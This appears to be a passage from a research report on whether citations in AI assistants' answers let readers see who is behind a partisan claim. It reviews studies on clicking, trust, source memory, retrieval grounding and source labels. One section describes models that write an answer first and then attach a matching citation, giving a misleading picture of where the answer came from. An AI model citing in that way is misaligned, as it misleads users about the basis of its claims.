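The link preserves the origin of the rent figure only if the woman notices it, opens it or recognises the site from its name, gives the figure less weight because of what she learns, and still remembers the source when her friend asks a month later. Suppose half of all readers notice the link, a fifth of those open it or recognise the site, four-fifths of those discount the figure, and a quarter of those still remember the party after a month. The link would then have worked for 2 per cent of readers (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.25).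 These numbers are invented, because nobody has followed the same readers through all four steps, but there is some evidence on each step.

### How often readers open links

In its June 2026 survey, the Reuters Institute asked people in 27 markets how often they click through to the original news source. Four per cent said they always or often do so from AI chatbots, compared with 19 per cent from search engines and 17 per cent from social media.

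These percentages cover everyone in the survey, including people who never use the service, and only 9 per cent of respondents in those markets used chatbots for news. If the 4 per cent all belong to that group, about 44 per cent of chatbot news users say they always or often click through. The rate for search would be the same if about 43 per cent of respondents used it for news. We can therefore infer little about individual users' habits from the gap between 4 and 19 per cent.

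The answers are also self-reported, and people may misremember what they do or give the answer that sounds responsible. Encouragingly, though, people who click through from chatbots are more likely than search or social media users to say they want to verify the news or learn more about the source.

Browsing records show that people rarely click on the sources cited in AI summaries. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, tracked 900 American adults for the Pew Research Center in March 2025. When a Google page had an AI summary, people clicked on one of the summary's sources in about 1 per cent of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits to these pages and 15 per cent of visits to pages without a summary.

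The 1 per cent figure is probably a little too low, because the researchers collected the search pages again in April, when the summaries may have cited different sources, and recorded at most three sources per summary. They also can't say that the summaries caused people to click less, though the difference remained after they controlled for the length and form of the query.

Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, studied desktop browsing in American households from October 2024 to July 2025. People visited an outside website from 5.4 per cent of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1 per cent of Google searches. The 5.4 per cent is not the rate at which people open the citations they see, because a session is a whole conversation, which may include many questions, and some sessions, such as those spent on a cover letter, involve no web search. But sessions surrounded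 by visits to reference sites, when people were presumably looking things up, had one of the lowest rates of visits to outside websites.

Shi and colleagues also report that 74.4 per cent of households that used ChatGPT never visited an outside site from it, compared with 9.6 per cent for Google. Much of this difference arises because the households used ChatGPT so little, averaging about seven sessions each over the ten months, against more than 200 Google searches. If every household had the same 5.4 per cent chance of visiting an outside site in each session, about two-thirds would have no visit on record after seven sessions.

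People who use AI for research don't click on links much more often. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026), a study of usage logs, found that people clicked on links in roughly 4 to 6 per cent of reports when the tool wrote a synthesis, and in at least 15 per cent when its job was to find papers. People seem to open sources mainly when they are looking for sources.

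In a small test, Ouyang and Narechania (2026, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*) asked 12 students to judge whether answers from nine assistants were accurate. Even so, the students clicked on only about 12 per cent of references in ChatGPT, the assistant whose references they used most, and hovered over about 22 per cent.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) also counted mouse movements in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. They had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. For 197 of them, the answers came with one or five small numerals that showed a web address when the mouse passed over them. Of these participants, 42.1 per cent checked a citation this way at least once, but they did so for only 9.8 per cent of the answers. Some of these checks may have been accidental, because five numerals are easier to brush with a mouse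 than one, and 58 per cent of the group with five checked at least once, compared with 25 per cent of the group with one.

The Association of Online Publishers, a British trade body, commissioned the polling firm Ipsos to survey 1,000 people in the UK. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that 26 per cent of ChatGPT users said they would click on at least one media link in an answer, compared with 34 per cent for a Google search with an AI summary.

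If anything, the publishers' survey overstates how often readers click, even though publishers want AI companies to pay for their work and so have an interest in showing that readers don't. Its figure is 34 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent in the Pew browsing records. The two studies differ in country, date and wording, but those differences can hardly explain such a large gap.

| Study | What counted as using a citation | Rate |
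|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Opening a source cited in a Google AI summary, per page visit | about 1% |
| Scientific research tool | Clicking on a link, per synthesised report | about 4–6% |
| Shi and colleagues | Visiting any outside website, per ChatGPT session | 5.4% |
| Ding and colleagues | Moving the mouse over a citation, per answer | 9.8% |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Clicking on a reference in ChatGPT when asked to judge accuracy | about 12% |
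| Reeves | ChatGPT users who say they would click on a media link | 26% |
| Reuters Institute | Chatbot news users who say they always or often click through | about 44% |

The rates aren't strictly comparable, but the two highest are the ones based on what people say about themselves.

### Judging a source by its name

Readers who recognise a site's name can judge an answer by it without opening the link. *Where Information Comes From*, a report by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), describes interviews with Americans and Indians who follow the news and use chatbots every week. Participants shared their screens and thought aloud as they worked. They typically opened the list of sources or hovered over the links and judged the answer by the sites' names, and few went on to read the pages.

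Whether readers can learn anything about a source at a glance depends on the assistant's design. Ouyang and Narechania examined nine assistants in July 2025. All nine put references in the text, but five used bare numbers there or elsewhere, and two showed no preview when the user hovered over a reference. Chapekis and colleagues note that on a phone, Google's AI summary may show no sources until the user taps "Show more".

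Whether a citation helps readers spot a biased source also depends on the source's name. Readers can recognize a link to the party's own website at a glance. But if the link reads "City Rent Watch", or leads to a local news site that copied the figure, a reader who judges by names will find nothing wrong.

Most of the people CNTI interviewed assumed that an answer reflected its sources accurately, and many took the presence of sources as a guarantee of quality. One American saw no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to". In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, a study of 20 people who used Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) also found that citations made answers seem more trustworthy, yet participants felt no need to check them.

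CNTI's interviewees checked an answer when it contradicted what they already thought or when a mistake would be costly, as with a legal question. Readers are therefore less likely to check partisan claims that suit them. A tenant who is already angry with the council has little reason to look into a figure that makes the council look bad, while a supporter of the council might open the link.

Some ways of checking a claim don't reveal where it came from either. The people interviewed most often checked by comparing the answers of two chatbots. In the Copilot study, people who checked facts often went to the same sources that Copilot had used. If both chatbots found the party's page, or one of the five sites that copied it, their agreement would show only that the party's figure had spread.

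### What citations do to trust

The experiment by Ding and colleagues was mainly about trust. ChatGPT answered each question in up to three sentences, and participants rated their trust in the answer from 1 to 10. Some participants got citations to pages that a Google search had found for the answer. Others got random links, taken from searches for other participants' questions. The researchers looked for the relevant links only after ChatGPT had answered, so even those were not the sources of its answers.

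Trust averaged 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 with one citation and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could be chance.

Ding and colleagues write that citations raised trust even when they were random, but their figures leave this uncertain. In their regression, relevant citations added 0.39 points and random ones only 0.13, which is small enough to be chance in groups of this size. However, participants could tell the two kinds apart only by moving the mouse over a numeral, which they did for a tenth of the answers. For these checks to account for the 0.27-point gap between random and relevant citations, they would have had to lower trust in the checked answers by nearly 3 points. Checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 points below the average for all answers with citations. The people who got random citations may have been a little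 less trusting to begin with.

The analysis also treated each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes all the results look more certain than they are.

Participants who checked citations trusted the answers less. Ding and colleagues take this as support for the idea that people monitor what they don't trust. The web addresses may also have put people off, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. After seeing a random link, participants trusted the chatbot's next answers as much as before. They trusted answers to political questions 0.31 points more than other answers. The researchers suspect that people phrase such questions to fit what they already believe.

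A much larger experiment gives a more precise estimate. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 Americans Google's AI answers to nine questions, most of them about public policy. One group of 785 saw the answers with clickable references, and another of 814 saw the same text without them. References raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.12. Both effects are smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation.

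For seven of the questions, Li and Aral also tested bad references. Each participant in the reference group got three answers in which one link was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Trust in these answers was 0.02 points lower, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Even on the first question, where participants spent the most time, a bad link did not lower trust, and the researchers found no other sign that people noticed.

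The abstract makes the stronger claim that references increase trust "even when those links and citations are incorrect or hallucinated". But the experiment shows only that one bad reference among good ones doesn't reduce trust in an answer, because the altered answers kept their other, valid links. Participants also couldn't have discovered a broken link without clicking on it, and references added only about one click for every three answers.

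The effect also varied by subject. References clearly raised trust in answers about inflation, jobs lost to AI and civilian oversight of the police. They made no clear difference for gun control, immigration, taxes on the wealthy, healthcare, vaccines or climate change. The estimates for single questions are less precise, so some effects may have gone undetected. Still, people may rely on references less when they already have firm opinions. Few readers have a firm opinion about how much rents have risen in their city, so a link may raise their trust in the party's figure.

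Users also seem to like citations for their own sake. In *Search Arena* (2025), people who compared two AI answers to the same question tended to prefer the one with more citations, and even irrelevant citations were associated with a higher chance of being preferred. These are correlations, and answers with many citations may be better in other ways. But readers comparing assistants can't safely treat frequent citation as a sign of accuracy. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found no significant relationship between citation frequency and accuracy across six models, although with so few models it could have detected only a very strong one. A link may also lead to a page that doesn't support the sentence citing it.

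The outlet an AI answer cites does seem to matter to people when they think about it. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) reports that more than 90 per cent of respondents to the AOP survey trusted an AI answer if they completely trusted the outlet it cited. The figure was about 25 per cent for an outlet they neither trusted nor distrusted, and about 10 per cent for one they completely distrusted.

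The publishers' interest matters more here because the survey supports their argument that AI companies depend on them. The survey questions also drew attention to the outlet, whereas a numbered citation at the end of a sentence does not. The direction of the result is still plausible, and it means readers can discount a source they distrust if they know which one it is. It also means a respected newspaper that quotes the party can make the party's figure seem more credible.

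A citation can therefore make the rent figure more believable without telling the reader that a party produced it. Everyone who sees the link gets this boost in belief, but only those who find out what is behind it have a reason for doubt. If a link raised belief by 2 points out of 100 among readers who only see it, and lowered belief by 18 points among those who recognise the party, more than one reader in ten would have to recognise the party for average belief to fall. Few readers open links, so if they had to open one to discover the source, the party would probably gain from being cited.

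### Whether readers remember the source

No published study seems to have tested whether people who read an assistant's answer later remember the outlets it cited. The Mannheim experiment came close, but it tested whether people remembered which website had shown a statement, not which sources an AI answer had cited. The closest evidence concerns news that people found through search engines and social media.

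For *'I Saw the News on Facebook'* (2017), a Reuters Institute study supported by Google, Kalogeropoulos and Newman tracked the desktop browsing of British internet users. They showed people the headline of a news story 10 to 48 hours after they had read it and asked which website it came from. The study included 1,609 people and 3,128 stories.

| How the reader reached the story | Named the right outlet | Remembered the route | Named the right outlet when it was their main news source |
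|---|---|---|---|
| From the outlet's own site | 81% | – | 92% |
| Social media | 47% | 67% | 80% |
| Search engine | 37% | 57% | 72% |

Readers who came to a story through a search engine or social media were more likely to remember how they had found it than who had published it.

Kalogeropoulos and Newman conclude from the last column that familiarity with an outlet matters more than the route. Guessing may explain part of this result. A reader who has forgotten where a story came from and names her usual news site will always be right in that column. The same guess will often be right if she went to the outlet directly, since 62 per cent of those stories came from the reader's main source, compared with 13 per cent of the stories found through search. However, most people who failed to name the right outlet said they couldn't remember, so outright guessing was probably uncommon. *News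 Brand Attribution in Distributed Environments*, the academic version of the study, controlled for people's media habits and still found that direct visitors were far more likely to name the right outlet.

People named the BBC for 12 per cent of the stories they had found through social media, making it the most common wrong answer after "I can't remember". The BBC is an obvious guess because it is Britain's best-known news outlet, but the error also resembles cases where people credit a believable claim to a reputable source.

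Readers were better at remembering well-known outlets. Among stories found through search, they correctly named the BBC 61 per cent of the time and the *Mirror* and the *Independent* 19 per cent. They would presumably name a little-known page, such as "City Rent Watch", even less often. Readers who came from social media remembered the outlet for 57 per cent of political stories and 31 per cent of entertainment stories, so people may be somewhat more likely to remember the source of a political claim.

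All of these readers had opened the story and spent at least five seconds on a page with the outlet's name on it. They had the headline to remind them, and no more than two days had passed. People who read an assistant's answer usually see the source's name in small type, if at all, and may not need the information for weeks, so probably fewer than 37 per cent of them would remember where it came from.

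### What citations are still good for

Citations can be worth having even if few readers use them. If 1,000 people see the same link and each has a 1 per cent chance of opening it, ten will do so on average, and the chance that nobody does is less than one in 20,000. Only one of them needs to recognise the party's site and say so in public. Because people tend to check what they disagree with, a partisan claim with a large audience is likely to reach someone with a motive to check it.

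This works better for a newspaper article than for an assistant's answer, because everyone reads the same article and the newspaper can print a correction under it. An assistant's answer is private, and the next person who asks may get different wording and different links. A reader who discovers that "City Rent Watch" belongs to a party can't warn the others who got the figure, and probably doesn't know they exist.

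Researchers and journalists are better placed to use citations on everyone's behalf. The counts of Russian state outlets in chatbot answers, and Yang's analysis of the outlets that AI search systems cite, both required links to count. Links also give a developer something to act on when an audit finds a bad source. But when some chatbots stopped citing the Pravda sites in 2025, they kept repeating the sites' claims.

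A link can also make up for a poor memory. If her friend questions the 31 per cent, the woman doesn't have to remember the party. She can open the link from the conversation on her phone, if she saved the conversation and the page is still there. But she has no reason to look unless someone questions the figure.

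## Retrieval grounding: what it fixes and what it passes on

The woman can follow a link to the party's page only if the assistant found and cited that page. Retrieval grounding makes this possible and also prevents many errors. But some of the pages the assistant finds belong to people with a stake in the answer.

### From question to answer

The assistant first turns the question about rents into one or more searches. Google told NPR that its AI summaries run several related searches in the background, so an answer may cover things the user never asked about. If one of those searches were "rent rises under the current council", the party's page would be the best match.

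The assistant then ranks the pages it has found. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) note that standard systems rank documents by how closely their meaning matches the question, regardless of who published them. Large search engines also use other signals, but their AI summaries don't simply reuse the ordinary ranking. In one audit of Google, about 30 per cent of the sites cited in AI summaries did not appear on the first page of results for the same search.

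The system goes through the best pages and selects the passages that fit the question, and a claim's origin is easily lost at this step. The 31 per cent figure may be in the middle of the page, while the line saying that a party pays for "City Rent Watch" is in the footer or on a separate "About us" page. Unless the developer attaches publisher information to every passage, the model may receive the figure without the party's name and so be unable to name the party in its answer.

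The model then writes the answer from the passages and from what it learned in training, and may drop the party's name even if it was there. Finally, the system attaches citations, and may cite a copy instead of the original, as several assistants did in a February 2025 test described in CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. Researchers gave eight search tools excerpts from news articles and asked where they came from. The tools answered more than 60 per cent of the 1,600 questions incorrectly, and some linked to copies on Yahoo News or AOL. Perplexity Pro cited republished versions for three of ten *Texas Tribune* articles, although the two companies had a partnership. Developers have since replaced those models, so the error rate is out of date, but the web is still full of copies. A site that copies a campaign's figure may be less likely to name its source than one that republishes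 a newspaper article under licence.

### Support, faithfulness and reliability

People often call an answer "grounded" without saying which of several properties they mean. A citation has support if the cited page backs up the sentence. It is faithful if the model drew on that page, which *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) defines as the document having a genuine causal influence on the statement. The page itself is reliable if it deserves to be believed.

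The table applies these terms to four invented answers about rents. It assumes that the statistics office's figure of 19 per cent is right.

| Answer | Where the model got it | Cited page | Supported? | Faithful? | Reliable page? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rents are up 31 per cent | "City Rent Watch" | "City Rent Watch" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rents are up 31 per cent | Training on the party's leaflets | A local news site that copied the figure | Yes | No | Usually |
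| Rents are up 31 per cent | A misreading of the statistics office's page | The statistics office's page | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rents are up 19 per cent | The statistics office's page | The statistics office's page | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first answer repeats campaign material word for word and cites the page it came from, so an audit that only compared answers with cited pages would count it as a success.

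The citation in the second answer hides the party. The reader would find the figure on a respectable local site and could not tell that the model had learned it from leaflets. Even a faithful citation would not have helped if the model had taken the figure from that site, because the site doesn't name the party. A citation can have all three properties and still lead to someone other than the person who first made the claim.

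### How often the cited pages support the answer

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) is the largest recent audit of whether cited pages support the claims in AI summaries. The researchers, at Washington University in St. Louis, ran 55,393 trending American searches in March and April 2026. They split the AI summaries that appeared into 98,020 claims and had a language model compare each claim with the pages the summary cited.

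Of all the claims, 11.0 per cent failed the comparison. No cited page mentioned 7.0 per cent of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7 per cent, and the cited pages contradicted each other on 1.4 per cent. Because a typical summary contained a dozen claims, only 42 per cent of summaries had no errors of this kind.

Summaries about politics did better than average, with 94 per cent of claims supported. But Google showed a summary for only 7.5 per cent of the political searches, so this result is based on 162 summaries.

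The overall rate may be too high, because the researchers did not read cited pages on social media and video sites. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the rate would fall to 5.3 per cent. On the other hand, a claim passed if any page cited in the summary supported it, and the typical summary cited eight pages. A reader who opens the link next to a sentence may therefore find nothing about it there, even though another cited page supports it.

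A second audit of the same Google feature had a much worse result. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. They estimated that the cited pages supported 57 per cent of the statements with a citation, with a wide margin of error from 45 to 69 per cent. A fifth of all statements were factual claims with no citation. When a parent asked about a child who had bumped their head, the summary advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

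Xu and colleagues found support for 95 per cent of claims in health summaries. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that their own questions were harder, since they came from a test of medical chatbots and averaged 44 words. Harder questions probably explain only a little of the gap between the two results. Support was similar for the shorter questions, and before the team corrected for its checking program's errors, it was 52 per cent for the simplest questions and 46 per cent for the most complex. How each team checked the claims may matter more. Agnoli and colleagues compared each statement only with the pages cited for it, not with everything the summary cited. Their program was also stricter than human checkers, who still found a third of a sample of 100 statements unsupported.

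In the European broadcasters' study, journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of answers, and beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content* reports that 20 per cent had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini had a significant problem in 76 per cent of its answers, mostly because of the missing links described earlier.

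No later round of the study seems to have appeared. In October 2025 the EBU said it was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis (EBU, 2025). In July 2026 it was still quoting the same figures at a United Nations event (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026).

### Whether the model used the page it cites

It is fairly easy to check from outside whether a cited page supports a sentence, because anyone can compare the two. It is much harder to check whether the citation is faithful, meaning that the model used the page to produce its answer. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) describes how a model that can already answer a question without the retrieved passages can write its answer first, then search the passages for one that fits and cite it. The citation is correct, but the model would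 have given the same answer without the passage.

One way to test whether an answer relies on the cited page is to remove the page and ask again. If the 31 per cent figure disappears, the page probably mattered. If it stays, it may have come from training data or another page. A researcher could tell which only by removing every page that contains the figure, which is possible in a laboratory but not on the open web.

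Few studies have measured citation faithfulness so far. *Cited but Unused* (2026) mentions one study of a large commercial model and another of a small open one, in which the model chose citations by simple rules of thumb, separately from writing the answer. Developers who train for correct answers have little reason to notice the problem. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* examined three search systems trained with rewards for final answers that matched a reference. The papers introducing those systems report answer quality, but not how many citations are faithful.

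The health audit gives indirect evidence that Google's summaries may not depend much on the pages they cite. Summaries with better-supported statements were no more accurate or complete by doctors' standards (a correlation of 0.01), and summaries without citations scored about as well as the rest. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the model may have answered mainly from training, or that the system looked for matching pages after writing the answer. But the pages may also have been poor, in which case following them closely would not have improved the advice. The study's results fit any of these explanations.

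An assistant may also use pages it doesn't cite. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2025 study by Strauss and colleagues, which found that some systems opened many pages and cited only a few. If the party's page was one the system read but didn't cite, the reader could check every link in the answer without coming across the party.

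### Whether the cited pages are reliable

Vykopal and colleagues asked ChatGPT (GPT-4o and GPT-5), Perplexity and Qwen Chat about 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, 20 on each of five topics. Each claim appeared in six prompts, three from a user who wanted to check it and three from one who already believed it. The researchers rated the reliability of the cited sites, mainly using Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news outlets. They then used a language model to check whether the cited pages supported the statements in the answers.

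| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Perplexity | Qwen Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of sources per answer | 14 | 20 | 6 | 8 |
| Rated sources that were credible | 75% | 71% | 86% | 80% |
| Rated sources that were not credible | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Answers that cited a disinformation site | 14% | 15% | 3.5% | 4% |
| Statements that any cited page supported | 83% | 85% | 86% | 74% |
| Statements that a credible page supported | 77% | 75% | 81% | 72% |
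| Statements that a non-credible page supported | 1.2% | 1.4% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The percentages of credible and non-credible sources don't add up to 100 because many sites had middling ratings. The support rows aren't exactly comparable with each other, since on some topics Qwen Chat scored higher for credible pages than for all pages.

On average, the assistants based little of what they wrote on non-credible sources, though some answers relied on them heavily. Qwen Chat seldom cited such sources, but when it did, they supported about 60 per cent of the factual statements in the answer. An audit that checked only whether the cited pages supported the statements would have scored those answers highly.

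The war in Ukraine was among the worst topics, with the assistants citing disinformation sites about 130 times. Roughly three-quarters of these were tied to Russian propaganda outlets. When GPT-5 switched to a slower "thinking" mode, its share of non-credible sources fell from 2.2 to 0.4 per cent. The model switched modes automatically, and in only 58 of 600 conversations, so the questions in those conversations may have differed from the others. All of these models are now more than a year old.

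The researchers excluded unrated sites from the credibility percentages. That is reasonable, but it means "City Rent Watch" would not have counted against any assistant. Small and new sites are the least likely to have a rating and the easiest for a campaign to set up.

Many of the pages that AI assistants cite appear to be AI-generated. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, classified about 16 per cent of the 19,154 cited pages they tested as AI-generated. The share was 28 per cent for Copilot, 15 for Gemini, 9 for Perplexity and 7 for ChatGPT.

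The true share is probably higher. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human-written texts, but it missed 31 per cent of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI text. If it missed AI text at the same rate in the cited pages, about 23 per cent of them would be AI-generated. However, the researchers couldn't confirm that all 105 articles were AI-written, and they couldn't read roughly a quarter of the cited pages.

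A page written by AI adds another synthesis between the reader and the original claim, and the party's name can be lost there even if the page is accurate and nonpartisan. AI also lets a campaign that once had to post the same text on five sites publish five differently worded versions, which neither a reader nor a program that looks for duplicates would easily recognise as coming from one source.

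### The same models with and without search

Despite these weaknesses, models generally answer factual questions much better with search than without it. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* tested models on multiple-choice questions about American and Canadian news with web search on and off. Without search, error rates rose by 31 to 46 percentage points. The models still got about 57 per cent right, but some of that was luck because each question had only five options. If they guessed at random whenever they didn't know, they knew the answer to about 46 per cent of the questions.

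Search also helps models handle false claims. *CommunityFact* (2026) tested models on misinformation that circulated after their training ended. Every model without web access did worse than the weakest model with it, regardless of size or ability to reason step by step.

Search can still make individual answers worse. *Look It Up* (2025) compared answers to the same questions with and without search for two OpenAI and two Anthropic models. Search rarely turned a right answer into a wrong one, and it more often corrected a wrong one. Many answers were wrong with or without search.

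DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) made the most relevant comparison for partisan claims in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. They had models rate 6,137 statements that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They measured agreement with PolitiFact by macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives each of the six ratings equal weight.

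GPT-4o scored 0.50 higher with search than without, and its smaller version scored 0.35 higher. Both Gemini models did worse with search. They rarely cited a page: one included links in only 14 answers and the other in none, so they may not have found much useful material.

Search produced large gains for GPT, but nearly half of its search-assisted answers linked to the PolitiFact article that contained the rating. Finding a published fact-check helps ordinary users, but it does not show that the models can judge a statement nobody has checked.

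The same applies to the study's best result. When DeVerna and colleagues supplied summaries of PolitiFact articles from a database, scores rose by an average of 233 per cent. The summaries included PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the first six results 98 per cent of the time, so the models' task was mostly to recognise the matching article and copy its rating. The database would have had no matching article for a claim like the rent figure.

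Most of these tests also measure whether an answer is true. Nobody seems to have compared, with search on and off, how often assistants name the interested party behind a true but selective claim. Search should help, because a model without it has no page to cite. But a model without search probably wouldn't have the party's figure if it was recent and concerned a single city. The woman might then get only a reply that no current data was available, which would be less helpful to her but wouldn't help the campaign.

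### Ranking pages by credibility

Developers could move bad pages down the ranking. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested a simple version, in which the system multiplies each page's similarity to the question by a weight for its type of source. Suppose the party's page has a similarity of 0.9 and the statistics office's page 0.6. On similarity alone, the party's page ranks first. With a weight of 0.5 for campaign material and 1.0 for official statistics, the party's page drops to 0.45 and the statistics office's page, still at 0.6, ranks first.

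In a collection of 120 health documents, this method raised the share of relevant pages among the first five results from 48 to 72 per cent. It also retrieved fewer of the misleading documents the researchers included. But the collection was tiny, and every document carried a label giving its source type. On the web, a campaign can choose how its site presents itself. If the system took "City Rent Watch" for a local news site and gave it a weight of 0.8, the page would score 0.72 and stay in first place.

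Other systems have a model judge each document's credibility instead of relying on labels. *ReliableRAG* (2026) tested one such system by adding three AI-written documents for each question, all supporting the same wrong answer. In one version of the test, an evaluator model scored the documents from 0 to 10. In the other, called ideal, every Wikipedia document automatically got 10 and every planted document got 1. The ideal version shows how well the method could work if somebody already knew which pages to distrust, but finding that out is most of the difficulty in the rent case.

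Higher source ratings may not improve accuracy much either. In the health audit, doctors rated summaries slightly higher when the cited pages had more signs of authority, such as a named medical author (a correlation of 0.10), and very slightly lower when the pages had more complete dates, references and disclosures. Xu and colleagues likewise found that the quality of a summary's sources had little to do with whether they supported its claims. Better ranking would therefore not remove most unsupported statements.

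Filtering also reduces coverage. Xu and colleagues used a list of ratings covering 11,520 sites and sections of sites, yet only 60 per cent of the pages cited in Google's summaries had a score. The rest included pages from social networks and from the official sites of companies and organisations, such as the American football league. A filter that excluded all unscored sites would lose the best source for a match schedule, while one that allowed them would also admit "City Rent Watch". Over 40 days, the summaries cited about 7,500 sites, more than half of them only once, so no team of raters could easily keep up.

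Restricting an assistant to credible pages would limit its answers most on local questions. Vykopal and colleagues found that credible pages supported only 53 to 67 per cent of the assistants' statements on local topics, compared with 81 to 87 per cent on health. A restricted assistant might have little to say about rents in one city, for example.

Someone has to decide which sources count as credible, and the existing ratings don't settle it. Aral and colleagues found that Google's AI summaries cited less credible sites than ordinary search results did, whereas a newer study by Xu and colleagues found the opposite. The advantage in the newer study depends on the comparison. The summaries' sources scored higher than the full first page of results, half of which were social media and similar sites, but slightly lower than the first three results. The advantage disappeared under a rating based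 on how news sites link to one another. Two other ratings also showed the advantage, but both had been used to build the study's main rating, so they weren't independent checks.

Ratings also have political consequences. DeVerna and colleagues found that the sources GPT cited were mostly both highly rated and left-leaning, even after they excluded PolitiFact. They suggest that the models or their search systems may favour the left, or that accuracy and political leaning may be correlated among the available sites. A developer who promoted highly rated sites only to improve quality could therefore shift answers towards one side, and people on the other side would have reason to ask who wrote the ratings. Vykopal and colleagues acknowledge that ratings such as those from Media Bias/Fact Check may reflect regional and cultural biases. Reasonable lists can also disagree, as they do on Al Jazeera.

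Part of the problem is that a credible source can still have a stake in the issue. A think tank that publishes accurate but selective figures would deserve a good rating for factual accuracy, but a reader would still want to know who funds it.

A filter can even hide an origin that the assistant would otherwise have shown. Suppose the system removes the party's own page because it is campaign material, but keeps a local news site that copied the figure without attributing it. The answer still includes the 31 per cent figure but no longer links to the party. Something similar happened with the Pravda sites' claims in 2025. To avoid this, the system would have to keep the party's page as evidence of where the figure came from, while giving the page little weight as evidence that the figure is right.

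## Showing who is behind a claim: labels, named sources and warnings

An assistant that knows a party is behind "City Rent Watch" still has to tell the reader. The table shows four ways to do this, with invented wording, and what the reader has to do in each case.

| Form | In the rent answer | What the reader has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A label or rating on the link | "City Rent Watch (funded by the opposition party)" | Look at the link, read the label and know what it implies |
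| The source's name in the sentence | "Rents are up 31 per cent, according to the opposition party" | Read the sentence and know who the party is |
| A note on the source's interest | "The party wants to unseat the council and chose the starting date" | Read a second sentence and apply it to the figure |
| A warning about the assistant | "AI answers can be one-sided" | Keep the warning in mind and work out which claim to doubt |

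Researchers have mostly tested labels and warnings. The label experiments used social media posts, videos and web links, so applying their results to AI answers takes some inference.

### Labels that readers overlook

YouTube puts a notice under videos from the Russian channel RT saying that the Russian government funds it. Nassetta and Gross (2020), in *State media warning labels can counteract the effects of foreign disinformation*, tested the notice twice. In April 2020 it was in a light grey box, and people who saw it were no more likely to know who funded RT than people who watched the same video without it. By July YouTube had made the box blue, and 51 per cent of those who saw it knew, about 10 points more than without a label. When the same words appeared on the screen for ten seconds before and after the video, 64 per cent knew.

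YouTube's notice therefore informed about one in six of the viewers who would not otherwise have known, and the on-screen version informed about four in ten.

The July video accused the American media of inventing stories about Russian interference. Without a label, it lowered trust in outlets such as CNN and NBC by about 5 per cent compared with a video about birdwatching. YouTube's notice reduced this effect, and the on-screen version seems to have removed it. The comparison with YouTube's notice is imperfect, because the participants in that group watched on YouTube while the others watched inside the survey.

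Twitter's label was less conspicuous, a line of small grey text under the account name. *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy* describes an experiment with 2,555 Americans in May 2022. On a scale from 1 to 4, participants rated the accuracy of false tweets from state outlets at 1.92 without the tag and 1.96 with it. A larger blue fact-check label below the tweet lowered the rating to 1.73.

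Depending on the version of the tag, only 15 to 31 per cent of participants correctly remembered it a few minutes later. Some of them were probably guessing, since 11 per cent of people who had seen no tag also reported one. Participants had paid attention to the tweets themselves, because 84 per cent could pick out one they had seen.

A label as small as Twitter's is likely to be even less effective on a link in an AI answer. Twitter's label was next to the text people were reading, but many readers of AI answers never look at the links.

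### Labels that readers interpret differently

Readers who notice a label still have to interpret it. A third of the participants in the Twitter experiment said they had at least moderate trust in state-affiliated media. In an exploratory analysis, people who trusted such media found false tweets more accurate with the tag than without it.

*Countering State-Controlled Media Propaganda Through Labeling*, a study of Facebook's labels led by Patricia Moravec, reports a similar result. In two experiments, the labels made people less willing to engage with a post if they noticed the label and had a poor opinion of the country it named. For a country they liked, such as Canada, a label could make them more willing. Similarly, a tenant who votes for the opposition party may take the party's name beside the rent figure as a recommendation.

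Moravec's team also compared real Facebook activity before and after the labels appeared. According to Engadget's *Facebook’s ‘state-controlled media’ labels appear to reduce engagement*, people shared the labelled pages' posts 34 per cent less afterwards and liked them 46 per cent less. NewsGuard's *Misinformation Monitor* (2023) reports that likes and shares for Russian, Chinese and Iranian state accounts rose by 70 per cent in the 90 days after X, formerly Twitter, removed its labels in April 2023.

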